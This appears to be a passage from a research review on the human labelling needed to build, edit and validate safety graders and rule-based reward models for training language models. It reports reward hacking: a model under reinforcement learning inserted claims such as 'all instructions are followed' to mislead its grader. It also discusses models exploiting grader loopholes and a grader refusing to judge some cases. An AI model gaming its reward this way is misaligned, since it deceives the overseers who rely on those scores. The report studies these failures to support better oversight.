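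The appendix that gives these results seems to have two column headings swapped. As printed, the smaller model with the full human data almost never refused a safe request and gave unsafe responses a quarter of the time. The large version showed the opposite pattern, and according to the text, the smaller one did too. With the headings switched back, the reduced run avoided unsafe content 95% of the time, about as often as the rule-based model, but answered only 72% of safe requests, compared with that model's 94%. The rows for the models trained on outdated safety data match the text only with the headings as printed, so the mistake may not affect the whole table. The F1 score is the same either way.

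Mu and colleagues call the result a ballpark estimate and warn that the comparison isn't direct, because annotators labelled one dataset and researchers the other. A bigger problem is that they matched the number of responses rather than the amount of labour. The 518 responses in the human data came from about 130 prompts, with four responses per prompt and one rating per response. The gold set holds an estimated 7,588 verdicts, nearly 15 times the number of ratings. To match that, the team would have had to keep about 1,900 prompts, or 28% of the human data, and nobody knows how a model trained on that much would have performed. The run shows that 518 ratings are too few to teach a model to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, but it doesn't show that a verdict is more useful than a rating.

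The 518 responses were also used differently in the two runs. In the reduced run, they were the reward model's only safety data. In the rule-based run, the team used them to tune a grader, which then scored every response to a safety prompt during training. The model in that run also learned from thousands of ideal responses written by a language model. Those examples weren't enough by themselves, since none of the finished model's hard refusals had the ideal style when the team left the rules out of the reward.

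### What a later edit could reuse

All of this labour went into building the system for the first time. Mu and colleagues call the method easy to update, but they didn't measure the work of changing a rule. In their closest experiment, a run with outdated human data, they added the complete set of rules to an old reward model. We can still work out from the system's parts what editing a single proposition would leave unchanged.

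| Edit | New verdicts from people | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Change whether an existing proposition is desirable | Few or none | New ideal responses, new weights |
| Change what a proposition means | Up to 518 | New grader instructions, new ideal responses if they no longer fit, new weights |
| Add a proposition | Up to 518, plus new responses if the gold set has too few examples | New grader instructions, new responses that show the behaviour, new weights |

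The maximum of 518 verdicts comes from labelling every response in the gold set once more, and is 5 to 7% of the number in the first build. A proposition that applies only to hard refusals would need 132 verdicts. The labels and instructions for the other 20 propositions stay valid unless the edit changes the boundary between two of them.

Refitting the weights needs no human labels and takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The team found that about 300 prompts for each type of response, with four machine-written responses to each prompt, were enough to keep the error rate low. A developer could also skip the fitting. When the team set fixed scores for the five classes by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, the smaller models reached an F1 of 93.1, only a point below the fitted version. But just 3% of their hard refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying all the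 scores by ten raised that to 68%, with an F1 of 92.9. Fitting the weights is probably worthwhile for an edit about style, such as one about apologies.

Outsiders can also reuse some of this material. OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) contains the gold labels and the fitting program, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Another company with similar rules could start with those labels, although it would have to check that they match its own policy.

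A developer can make some edits even cheaper by saving the grader's answers. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had a language model record a fixed list of facts about each prompt and response, such as whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these facts into a verdict on each response, and the verdicts determine which of two responses is better. If a developer changes a rule, a program can recalculate every preference from the stored facts without running the language model again. None of the eight rules uses the recorded fact about whether a response contains warnings or disclaimers, so a developer who wanted to discourage disclaimers could add a rule and have new preference labels almost immediately.

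This works only if the new rule depends on something the model has already recorded correctly. Lyu and Rahmani didn't validate the stored facts about responses, so somebody would still have to check a sample before relying on the facts about disclaimers.

The saving in judgements could be much larger for a single edit than for the first build. Suppose a developer adds a proposition that applies only to hard refusals. Rating all the responses to the baseline's 3,152 hard-refusal prompts again would take about 12,600 ratings, while labelling the new proposition would take 132 verdicts. A sensible developer would collect fewer ratings, but even 2,000 or 3,000 well-chosen comparisons would be 15 to 23 times as many judgements as the edit needs. This assumes that 132 labelled responses are enough to tune the grader on the new proposition and detect its mistakes.

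## How many expert labels does it take to check a grader on a new rule?

A developer could use the 132 hard refusals in OpenAI's gold set to check a grader on a new rule about such responses. If the grader gets 90% of them right, its accuracy on all the responses it will score is probably between 85% and 95%. That may be good enough for a rule about apologies, but the check is much less useful for a rule that the model breaks only 5% of the time, because only six or seven of the 132 responses would break it.

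### From precision to a number of labels

Suppose an expert labels $n$ responses drawn at random, and the grader agrees with the expert on a share $a$ of them. Another random draw would give a slightly different share. The standard error measures how much the share typically varies between draws:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured share contains the true accuracy in about 95% of draws. With 100 labels and 90% agreement, the standard error is 3 points, so the margin is about ±6 points. To find how many labels a chosen margin $m$ requires, the developer solves for $n$:

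$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

For a margin of ±3 points at 90% accuracy, this gives $3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0009$, or about 384.

| Margin | Labels needed at 90% | Labels needed at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| ±6 points | 96 | 171 |
| ±5 points | 138 | 246 |
| ±3 points | 384 | 683 |
| ±2 points | 864 | 1,537 |
| ±1 point | 3,457 | 6,147 |

A small batch of labels is enough to detect a bad grader. If a grader using the first draft of its instructions judges 35 of 50 responses correctly, its accuracy is 70% ± 13 points, which already rules out 90%. So it makes sense to start with a small batch and pay for more labels only once the grader looks good. A seemingly perfect grader needs more caution, because with no mistakes in 100 labels the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

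The formula also holds only if the responses are independent and the expert is always right. Responses to the same prompt tend to be similarly easy or hard to grade, so labeling four responses to each of 100 prompts gives a less precise estimate of the grader's accuracy than labeling one response to each of 400 prompts. If experts mislabel 5% of responses, and their mistakes are independent of the grader's, a grader with a true accuracy of 90% will appear to have 86%, and adding more labels of the same quality won't correct the error.

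Some published gold sets are far smaller than these numbers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code samples, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39, so the agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model, as the paper acknowledges. For a yes-or-no verdict, 15 expert labels would give a margin of ±15 points around 90% agreement.

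### Why rare violations dominate the count

If the model breaks a rule in 5% of its responses, 400 random labels will include about 20 violations. Suppose the grader catches 16 of them. Its measured detection rate is 80%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 points. The 1.96 rule is unreliable for so few cases, and a more careful method (the Wilson interval) puts the true rate between 58% and 92%. The developer has paid for 400 labels and still doesn't know whether the grader misses one violation in twelve or two in five.

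Measuring this detection rate to within 5 points takes 246 violations. To find that many in randomly chosen responses, experts would have to label about 4,900 responses if the model broke the rule 5% of the time, or 24,600 if it broke the rule only 1% of the time.

Overall accuracy can hide missed violations when violations are rare, as it may have done with threatening language in OpenAI's gold set. If 5% of responses are violations, a grader that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of compliant responses is right 94.25% of the time, while a grader that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for averaging the detection rate with the share of compliant responses that the grader correctly passes, which gives 87.5% for the first grader and 50% for the second. This measure doesn't depend on how common violations are, but with only 20 violations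 in the sample, its margin of error is still about ±9 points.

The violation rate does matter for training, though. Out of 1,000 responses, this grader would correctly flag 40 violations and wrongly flag about 48 compliant responses, so more than half of the penalties would go to responses that followed the rule.

### Looking for violations on purpose

A developer can avoid labelling thousands of compliant responses by *enriching* the sample so that it contains more violations. One way is to have experts label more of the responses the grader flagged. With the same grader and 10,000 responses, the numbers would be as follows:

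| | Responses | Violations among them | Expert labels | Violations the experts find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 875 | 400 | 200 | about 91 |
| Not flagged | 9,125 | 100 | 200 | about 2 |

Experts now find about 93 violations with the same 400 labels. The grader caught 91 of them, which suggests a detection rate of 98%, but the true rate is 80%. The sample includes almost a quarter of the flagged responses and only 2% of the others, so it leaves out nearly all the violations the grader missed.

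The developer can correct for this by scaling each group back up to its full size. That brings the estimate back to about 80%, but the estimated number of missed violations now depends on two labels, and the standard error is about 11 points, slightly worse than with plain random sampling. Labelling flagged responses is therefore a poor way to study misses. It works well for studying false alarms, because it cuts the standard error for the share of flags that are correct from about 8 points to 3.5.

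To find violations the grader missed, the developer needs another clue to where they are, such as a keyword search, a second grader, or the first grader's probabilities. Responses that fell just short of being flagged are a good place to look. The developer still has to record each response's chance of being sampled and weight the results accordingly.

A developer can also have a language model write violations, as Mu and colleagues did when they generated conversations to cover each proposition. With 200 of these, the standard error of an 80% detection rate is under 3 percentage points. Invented violations may be more blatant than real ones, which would make the grader look better than it is. Experts also need to confirm that each invented example breaks the rule.

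Accuracy on an enriched set isn't the accuracy the grader will have in use. If half the gold set consists of violations, the example grader scores 87.5%, although it would be right on 94.25% of real responses. The developer can convert between them with

$$a = \pi d + (1-\pi)(1-f)$$

where $\pi$ is the real share of violations, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate.

### Why tuning labels can't also be the test

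Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of the grader's instructions on 100 labelled responses, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. Some will score higher by luck. If their mistakes were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score between 95% and 96% on average, and the researcher would choose that version and report its score. Real versions share many of their mistakes, which reduces this effect. But the researcher may also rewrite the instructions to fix particular mistakes, or copy some of the labelled responses into them as worked examples, and either change can raise the score on those responses without improving accuracy on new ones.

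Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, treat this as a budgeting problem. They study panels of several graders, where a developer needs labels to rank the graders, to fit a formula that combines their verdicts, and to choose among the resulting candidates. Their suggested split is 1:2:1, so a developer with 400 labels would spend 100 on ranking, 200 on fitting and 100 on choosing. The possible loss from choosing badly grows in proportion to

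$$\sqrt{\frac{\log |C|}{n_V}}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of candidates and $n_V$ the number of labels reserved for choosing. Doubling the candidates from 21 to 42 raises this by only 11%, while cutting the labels from 300 to 100 raises it by 73%. The bound applies only if the developer fixes the list of candidates before looking at those labels. A researcher who reads the mistakes and then writes a new version has broken that condition.

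The team tested seven graders on four datasets, using 20 to 800 labels to fit each method of combining the graders' verdicts. They compared simple formulas, such as a weighted average, with a lookup table that learns a separate answer for each pattern of verdicts. The simple formulas had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. Seven yes-or-no graders can produce 128 patterns, so a few hundred labels leave many patterns with little or no data. The table did well on artificial data where the right answer depended on six graders jointly, once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. For one new rule and a few hundred labels, a single grader or a simple average is the sensible choice.

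Even the 1:2:1 split leaves no unused labels for testing, since the developer has used all of them to make decisions. Zhu and colleagues set aside another 200 to 600 labels per dataset to measure how well the chosen panel worked. A developer who wants a trustworthy accuracy figure has to do the same. Once the developer changes the grader in response to mistakes in the test set, those labels become tuning labels too.

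### Getting more from each label

A developer can use other models' scores to choose which responses experts label, instead of drawing them at random. In *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), several language models first score every response. The method then draws 20 random subsets, measures how closely the grader's scores correlate with the other models' scores in each, and picks the subset whose correlation is nearest to that of the full set. Experts label only that subset. The assumption is that a subset typical of how models agree with one another will also be typical of how the grader agrees with people.

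Across five graders and 15 sets of human ratings, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels, this method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection. It reached the same error with 32.5% fewer labels. In a medical example, 25 labels were as effective as 50, which saved $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour. However, the method beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, and at 50 labels the two were about even. The team also measured correlation between scores but warns against confusing it with accuracy. Even a well-chosen set of 50 responses would contain only two or three violations of a rule that the model breaks 5% of the time.

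*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports a larger saving. The paper compares keeping only the five most accurate graders with keeping all of them and using labels to learn how far to trust each one. On the RewardBench test, the full panel of 104 graders reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five needed more than 300. Log loss is a penalty that grows as a grader gives less probability to the correct answer. The theory is sound, because a grader that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once a developer knows to reverse its verdicts.

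The experimental numbers are hard to accept, so the figure of 75 is a poor basis for a budget. On another test, JudgeBench, a majority vote of the graders was right 70.4% of the time before calibration and 100% of the time after it. Calibration only converts the share of votes into a probability, so it could not normally fix every wrong answer. The likeliest explanation is that the correct answer was coded as 1 for every pair, and the calibration step learned to predict 1. Some of Li's more flexible methods had a log loss of 0.001, which is what a method would get by always giving the correct answer a probability of 0.999, the highest Li allowed. Li attributes those results to memorisation and advises against using those methods, but the method Li recommends also reached 100% accuracy.

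In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) combine a few human comparisons with more than 410,000 judgements from 21 language-model graders. They showed the graders each pair of responses in both orders to correct for any preference for whichever came first. From these judgements they extracted a consensus ranking of the chatbots that had written the responses, then adjusted it using the human comparisons.

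Their analysis shows when this helps. If people rank $N$ chatbots using $n$ human comparisons alone, the expected excess error is about $(N-1)/2n$. If the developer assumes that human preferences follow the graders' consensus and only estimates how strongly, it is about $1/2n + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the error from that assumption. For 20 chatbots and a perfect consensus, each human comparison is then as informative as 19 used alone. If $\Delta$ is 0.01, the advantage disappears at about 900 comparisons, and with more than that the developer would do better using human data alone. Cai and colleagues also developed a version that gives the human data more weight as the consensus proves unreliable.

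In tests on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of human votes on chatbot responses, the method ranked 20 models well with so few comparisons that human data alone sometimes couldn't produce a ranking. Human data alone needed 800 comparisons to produce one reliably. But ranking 20 chatbots is easier than deciding which of thousands of responses break a rule. The graders' consensus is also likely to help least when a company adopts an unusual rule, since their shared preferences won't reflect it.

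### Why debiasing saves at most half the labels

A developer also needs to know how often the trained model follows the rule. A grader can check 100,000 responses cheaply, and experts can label a few hundred of them to correct the grader's bias. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) works out how many labels this can save.

Let $s$ be 1 if a response really follows the rule and 0 if it breaks it, and let $\tilde{s}$ be the grader's verdict. With $n$ expert labels and $N$ further responses that only the grader has checked, the corrected estimate of the model's pass rate is

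$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

The average over the $N$ responses has little random error but may be biased, and the average difference on the labelled responses corrects the bias. If the developer weights this estimate optimally against the plain average of the expert labels, $n$ labels are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

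where $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. More grader verdicts can't raise this limit. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can beat it either, provided that verdicts are yes or no, the responses are a random sample, and the method uses nothing about a response except its verdicts.

They then proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever the grader's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the model's pass rate. Each expert label is then worth at most two labels used without the grader, because such a grader is wrong at least as often as the model breaks the rule. If both rates are 5%, the best case is that the grader catches every violation and all its mistakes are false alarms. Even then, half its flags are wrong, and each label is worth only 1.9 labels used without the grader.

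A better grader escapes the limit. If the grader makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model makes violations, the cap rises from 2 to $2/\varepsilon$. The formula gives these values for 400 expert labels and an unlimited number of grader verdicts:

| Responses that break the rule | Violations caught | False alarms | Grader's accuracy | 400 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
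| 5% | 80% | 5% | 94.25% | 600 |
| 5% | 95% | 1% | 98.8% | 1,800 |
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 87.5% | 940 |

The same grader saves more labels when the model breaks the rule half the time than when it does so 5% of the time. A developer who has just changed a rule will therefore get the most help from the grader before training, when violations are common, and less as the model learns the rule.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the saving in expert labels exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the saving still didn't exceed a factor of two when the evaluated model was better than the grader. Graders have improved a lot since then, but so have the models they check, and the limit depends on how the two compare. The limit also applies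 to cheap human labels, so if crowdworkers make more mistakes about a rule than the model does, their judgements can at best halve the number of expert labels.

The theorem is about the model's pass rate, so measuring the grader's detection rate still takes a few hundred expert-labeled violations.

### A grader that a model trains against

Calibration brings a grader's scores closer to human scores, but it doesn't make the grader safe to train against. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of adjusting scores from four graders on five datasets. Fourteen brought the scores significantly closer to human ratings, but the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.494 both before and after. If a grader scores a response that breaks the rule above one that follows it, it will usually still do so after calibration. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on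 which responses score higher than others, so it would still reward the wrong one.

Training also changes how often each of the grader's mistakes occurs. Suppose the grader misses any apology written as a rhetorical question, and one response in 1,000 contains one. A random gold set of 400 responses has a 67% chance of containing none. A training run with 100,000 rollouts would produce about 100, and the model would receive a higher reward for each than for an apology the grader noticed. The phrasing would become more common, and the detection rate the developer measured before training would no longer hold. Labelling more responses before training does not solve this, because the sample-size formulas apply only when the labelled responses resemble the ones the grader will score.

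The developer therefore needs small batches of fresh labels during training, on responses from the current version of the model. Once a loophole appears in 5% of responses, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Checking the highest-reward responses first should reveal the loophole sooner.

For a new proposition, a reasonable plan would be 100 labels for tuning the grader, 400 for testing it (half of them violations) and five batches of 60 for checking it during training. The test would measure an 80% detection rate to within about 6 points and a 5% false-alarm rate to within 3. The plan takes 800 labels in total, about six times the 132 available from OpenAI's hard refusals. A developer who collected 2,000 to 3,000 new comparisons would need similar checks during training, because a model can also exploit a reward model's mistakes. With these checks counted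 for both methods, the comparisons would take about three to four times as many human judgements as the rule edit, instead of the 15 to 23 times found by comparing them with 132 labels.

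## Can a grader be fitted to a new rule without new human labels?

A developer can often get a grader to apply a new rule without collecting new human labels. Checking whether the grader applies the rule as intended is harder, and attempts to do this without human judgment have gone badly.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes the strongest claim that changing a rule takes little work. It announced two models that label text according to whatever policy a developer gives them. Each model takes the policy and the text as input, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. To change the rule, the developer edits the policy document. An ordinary safety classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so the developer must retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and can update its policies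 faster than it could retrain a classifier. These models filter content and don't supply rewards, but a reward grader does a similar job.

According to the announcement, before any edit to the policy, OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements about how policies apply. The company also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that only reads the policy.

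### Three ways to adjust a grader

The easiest adjustment is to reword the grader's instructions. If a grader doesn't count "Unfortunately, I can't help with that" as an apology and the developer thinks it should, the developer can add a sentence to the instructions that includes it. Writing the sentence takes a minute, but someone first has to read the grader's verdicts to find the problem.

A developer can also put examples in the instructions, each with a response and its correct verdict. This takes only a few labels, but a person has to choose them carefully, because one wrong verdict among three examples could cause the grader to misjudge borderline responses.

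Fine-tuning, which changes the grader's parameters, takes far more human labels. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta fine-tuned a grader to check whether responses follow complicated instructions. Experts marked each criterion for a response as met or not and explained why. Meta first trained the grader to imitate these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts. It then trained the grader on about 14,000 prompts, with a reward equal to the share of criteria on which the grader matched the expert. The grader's F1 score against expert verdicts, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. If the training rubrics had six to ten criteria each, like those in Meta's benchmark, the experts gave roughly 84,000 to 190,000 verdicts.

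Labelling on that scale would be too expensive just to change one rule. But every prompt in Meta's system has its own rubric, so the grader had to learn to apply criteria in general, and Meta can reuse it when a criterion changes. However, OpenAI's o3-mini scored about the same (0.723) without this training, so a developer could have prompted that model instead of collecting the labels.

| Adjustment | What people supply for one new rule | What helps with later rules |
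|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions | A sentence or two, after reading the grader's mistakes | Very little |
| Add examples | A few labelled responses | Very little, unless the rules are similar |
| Fine-tune on expert verdicts | Nothing, if the grader has already learned from many criteria | Practice in applying written criteria |

Meta's project also includes a rule change that seems to have needed no new human labels. During reinforcement learning, the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the grader into giving high rewards. He et al. added two criteria to every rubric: that the response be free of such artifacts and that it be complete. They report that this solved the problem, and they describe no new labelling. Their evidence consists of example responses, but this kind of artifact is easy to see.

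### How well graders apply unfamiliar rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three written policies. The model has to list every rule the conversation breaks. The simplest policies contain independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest level rewrites everything using invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

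GPT-5.5 got all 16 verdicts right in 54.0% of cases at the simplest level and 12.9% at the hardest. These scores understate how well it would do as a grader, because one wrong verdict makes the whole list count as wrong. For a reward, the share of correct verdicts matters more. Zhang and colleagues also report wrong verdicts as a share of the rules that either the model or the answer key marked as broken. This share was 10.3% at the simplest level, which is about 0.6 wrong verdicts out of 16, given 5.5 broken rules per conversation. The same calculation gives rough estimates for the other levels.

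| Policy | Rules per policy | Whole list correct | Verdicts correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 96% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 96% |
| With invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 91–94% |

About half the rules at the simplest level are distractors that the conversation never triggers, and models rarely get those wrong. On the other half, GPT-5.5 was probably right about 92 or 93% of the time. That is close to the 93.6% that OpenAI's 2024 grader reached after people had tuned its instructions for each proposition, although the two tests aren't comparable in difficulty. This is good evidence that changing a rule takes little work, because a strong model can now apply a rule it has just read about as well as an older one did after several rounds of tuning.

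However, language models wrote these policies and voted on the correct answers. Human experts checked only a sample of the answers and agreed with over 90% of them. So the test shows that a model can apply a clearly written rule the way other models do. GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of the conversations, which would be a nuisance in a grader for safety rules.

Models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the chatbot was denying the claim. They also applied exceptions when a phrase merely resembled the condition. A grader could make this mistake with a rule such as "no apologies, except to people who write about harming themselves." Giving the grader one rule at a time, with the relevant context, can greatly improve its accuracy. On policies with exceptions, this raised the share of lists that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got right from 2.0% to 42.3%.

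OpenAI's own test of that model was also strict, since an answer counted only if it was correct under several policies at once. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3%, the same model without the specialised training scored 32.5%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each test used. If there were five and errors on them were unrelated, a score of 52.2% would mean about 88% accuracy on each policy.

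Training a grader on old rules helps it apply new ones. *When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 500 student essays that people had scored under six rubrics. A small Llama model was trained on four of the rubrics and tested on the other two. Training raised its macro F1, which gives each of the five possible scores equal weight, from 0.222 to 0.353. Adding human labels for the test essays under the old rubrics raised it to 0.431. A developer couldn't add such labels during reinforcement learning, because nobody has labelled the rollouts under any rule. GPT-5 reached 0.450 with no training on the task, but gave the exact score only 53% of the time. As in Meta's case, a developer would gain at least as much by choosing a better model as by collecting verdicts to fine-tune a weaker one.

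Graders also do worse on specialist criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons (2025)* reports an average AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.811 for criteria on general topics and 0.768 for those on expert topics. Measuring this gap required people to judge responses to 500 prompts of each kind.

### Letting graders' disagreements guide the edit

If several graders read a clause differently, the clause may be unclear. A developer could find and rewrite such clauses without new human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this idea with five graders: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It used three datasets that people had already scored, SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench (medical conversations) and USR Topical-Chat (casual dialogue).

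Han and Kim divided the scoring guidelines into 75 clauses and had five judges give a pass or fail verdict on each clause for a fifth of the material. A clause's disagreement rate was the share of the ten pairs of judges that gave different verdicts. They selected the clauses with the highest rates, up to five per guideline and never more than half of a guideline's clauses. Claude Opus 5.5 read the responses that had divided the judges, along with the judges' reasons, and rewrote each selected clause. Where possible, the new clause came with examples that the judges had unanimously passed or failed. Han and Kim used the human scores only at the end, to measure the result.

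Adding examples or context to almost any clause might raise agreement, so as a control they had the same model rewrite clauses chosen at random from the rest. Each version of the guidelines had 23 rewritten clauses.

To measure agreement among the judges, Han and Kim used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how much the judges' scores for the same item differ, and $D_e$ is how much they would differ if someone shuffled the scores at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On a five-point scale, a 1 against a 5 counts as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. On SummEval, alpha rose by 0.069, from 0.577 to 0.646, so the judges' disagreement fell from about 42% of the chance level to 35%. The control reached only 0.572, so it did matter which clauses they rewrote.

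To compare the judges with the experts on SummEval, they used Kendall's tau. Take every pair of summaries and check whether the judges and the experts put them in the same order. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ the number in the opposite order. A tau of 0.5 means that the judges ordered 75% of pairs as the experts did. It was 0.501 with the original guidelines and 0.494 after the rewriting. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, or from about two pairs in a hundred worse to one better. A small improvement is still possible, but the judges clearly moved much closer to each other than to the experts.

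| Collection | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | −0.007 (Kendall's tau) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 (macro F1) |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 | +0.005 (Spearman correlation) |

Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Neither HealthBench nor USR met that standard, and neither showed a significant change in agreement with people after Han and Kim corrected for making nine comparisons. HealthBench was a weak test because the edits affected only 15% of its items. On all three collections, the judges agreed with people slightly more after the random clauses were rewritten than after the disputed ones were, but each of those differences could be due to chance.

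This probably happens because a disputed clause has more than one reasonable reading, and the model that rewrites it picks one without being told which the annotators used. If "relevant" could mean "covers the main points" or "leaves out unimportant ones", a rewrite can lead all five judges to apply the first meaning when the experts used the second. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then settling their meaning with a few human labels or the original annotation instructions. Finding these clauses is cheap, since even the full evaluation of six versions of the guidelines cost only $236.69.

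The result is less damaging for a developer writing a new rule, because the developer decides what the rule means, whereas Han and Kim were trying to recover what existing annotators had meant. Someone on the team can read a rewritten clause, look at the ten responses the judges disagreed on, and accept or reject the new reading. That might take half an hour. It is still human labelling, but the disagreements show where it is most useful.

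Deleting disputed criteria may work better than rewriting them. Han and Kim mention another method, CalibratedRubric, that raised agreement with human labels on JudgmentBench by removing criteria on which judges disagreed. That could improve a long rubric, but a developer can't delete the rule that prompted the edit, even if judges disagree on it.

### The same edit can help one grader and hurt another

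Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, changed the rubrics that graders received and measured how closely the scores followed existing human ones. They used student essays on three topics, and chatbot responses to 50 sets of instructions. The graders were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both old by now. These are some of the results, in Kendall's tau:

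| | All criteria in one call | Separate call for each criterion | Separate calls, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, word choice in essays | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Llama, word choice in essays | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama, following instructions | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Asking each question in a separate call helped in most comparisons. It helped most with instruction following, where graders that answered all the questions at once leaned heavily towards "yes". There were exceptions. For example, GPT-4o judged the content of one group of essays better in a single call (0.652 against 0.610).

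Adding examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on every essay criterion. But the same additions significantly lowered Llama's agreement on three of the five criteria for the first essay topic, compared with separate calls alone. When Huynh and colleagues cut a long set of examples to three, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on one topic but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on another.

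Agreement tended to be lower with more complex rubrics, but the evidence for this is weaker because the essay topics also differed in other ways. Splitting a rubric into parts helped GPT-4o most on the topic with the most complicated overall rubric, and much less on the others.

When the graders scored word choice, adding examples and context led GPT-4o to put about five more pairs of essays in every hundred in the same order as people did, and Llama about two fewer. Each grader became more consistent with itself, as its scores on separate criteria matched its own overall scores more closely. Without human scores, a developer could not have told that the change had helped GPT-4o but made Llama worse.

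A model that revises the rubric may also pull it towards the model's own standard. *Rubrics Carry the Standard (2026)* reports this drift in revisions by three different models. The paper also cites an experiment in which edits that kept the criteria and passed the usual validation still shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9% on the material of interest. Models trained on those preferences picked up the shift. A developer should therefore check the new wording on the kinds of requests the rule is meant for, because good results on a general test set may not carry over.

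A written rule may leave out some of what human raters know. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* compared graders with human raters and found that they agreed most when the rubric referred to something visible in the text. They agreed less where the meaning of a score seemed to depend on a convention, such as judging a language learner's essay against those of other learners. The study couldn't separate the effect of such conventions from other possible causes, such as the graders' tendency to avoid top scores. If missing conventions are the main cause, a developer could add them to the instructions without collecting more labels, but would first have to notice that they were missing.

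### Which old labels survive an edit

A gold label stays correct as long as the question it answers keeps its meaning, even if the developer rewrites the grader's instructions. For example, *Rubricon (2026)* compared two sets of grader instructions on four models, using more than 3,400 verdicts that experts had already given for another project. The paper's own instructions generally produced better agreement with the experts, and the comparison required no new labels.

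When an edit changes the meaning of a criterion, some of its labels may still hold.

| Edit | Old labels for that criterion | What people must label |
|---|---|---|
| Change the weight, or reward the absence of the behaviour | All valid | Nothing |
| Reword the instructions without changing the meaning | All valid | Nothing, if some labels remain that nobody used for tuning |
| Widen the meaning | "Yes" labels valid | Responses labelled "no" |
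| Narrow the meaning | "No" labels valid | Responses labelled "yes" |
| Replace the criterion, or add one | None | A full new set of several hundred |

Suppose 100 of the 132 hard refusals in OpenAI's gold set contained an apology, and the developer then decided to count "unfortunately" as an apology too. Those 100 would still contain an apology, so a person would have to recheck only the other 32, and a text search for "unfortunately" could reduce that number further.

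The cheapest way to reverse a rule is to reverse its weight and leave the grader's question unchanged. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tried reversing the question. They had a small model rewrite medical criteria to mean the opposite, then asked another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to grade the same responses again. The grader's verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the first model may not always have written a true opposite. The grader also kept its verdict 62% of the time when the researchers reversed the response instead.

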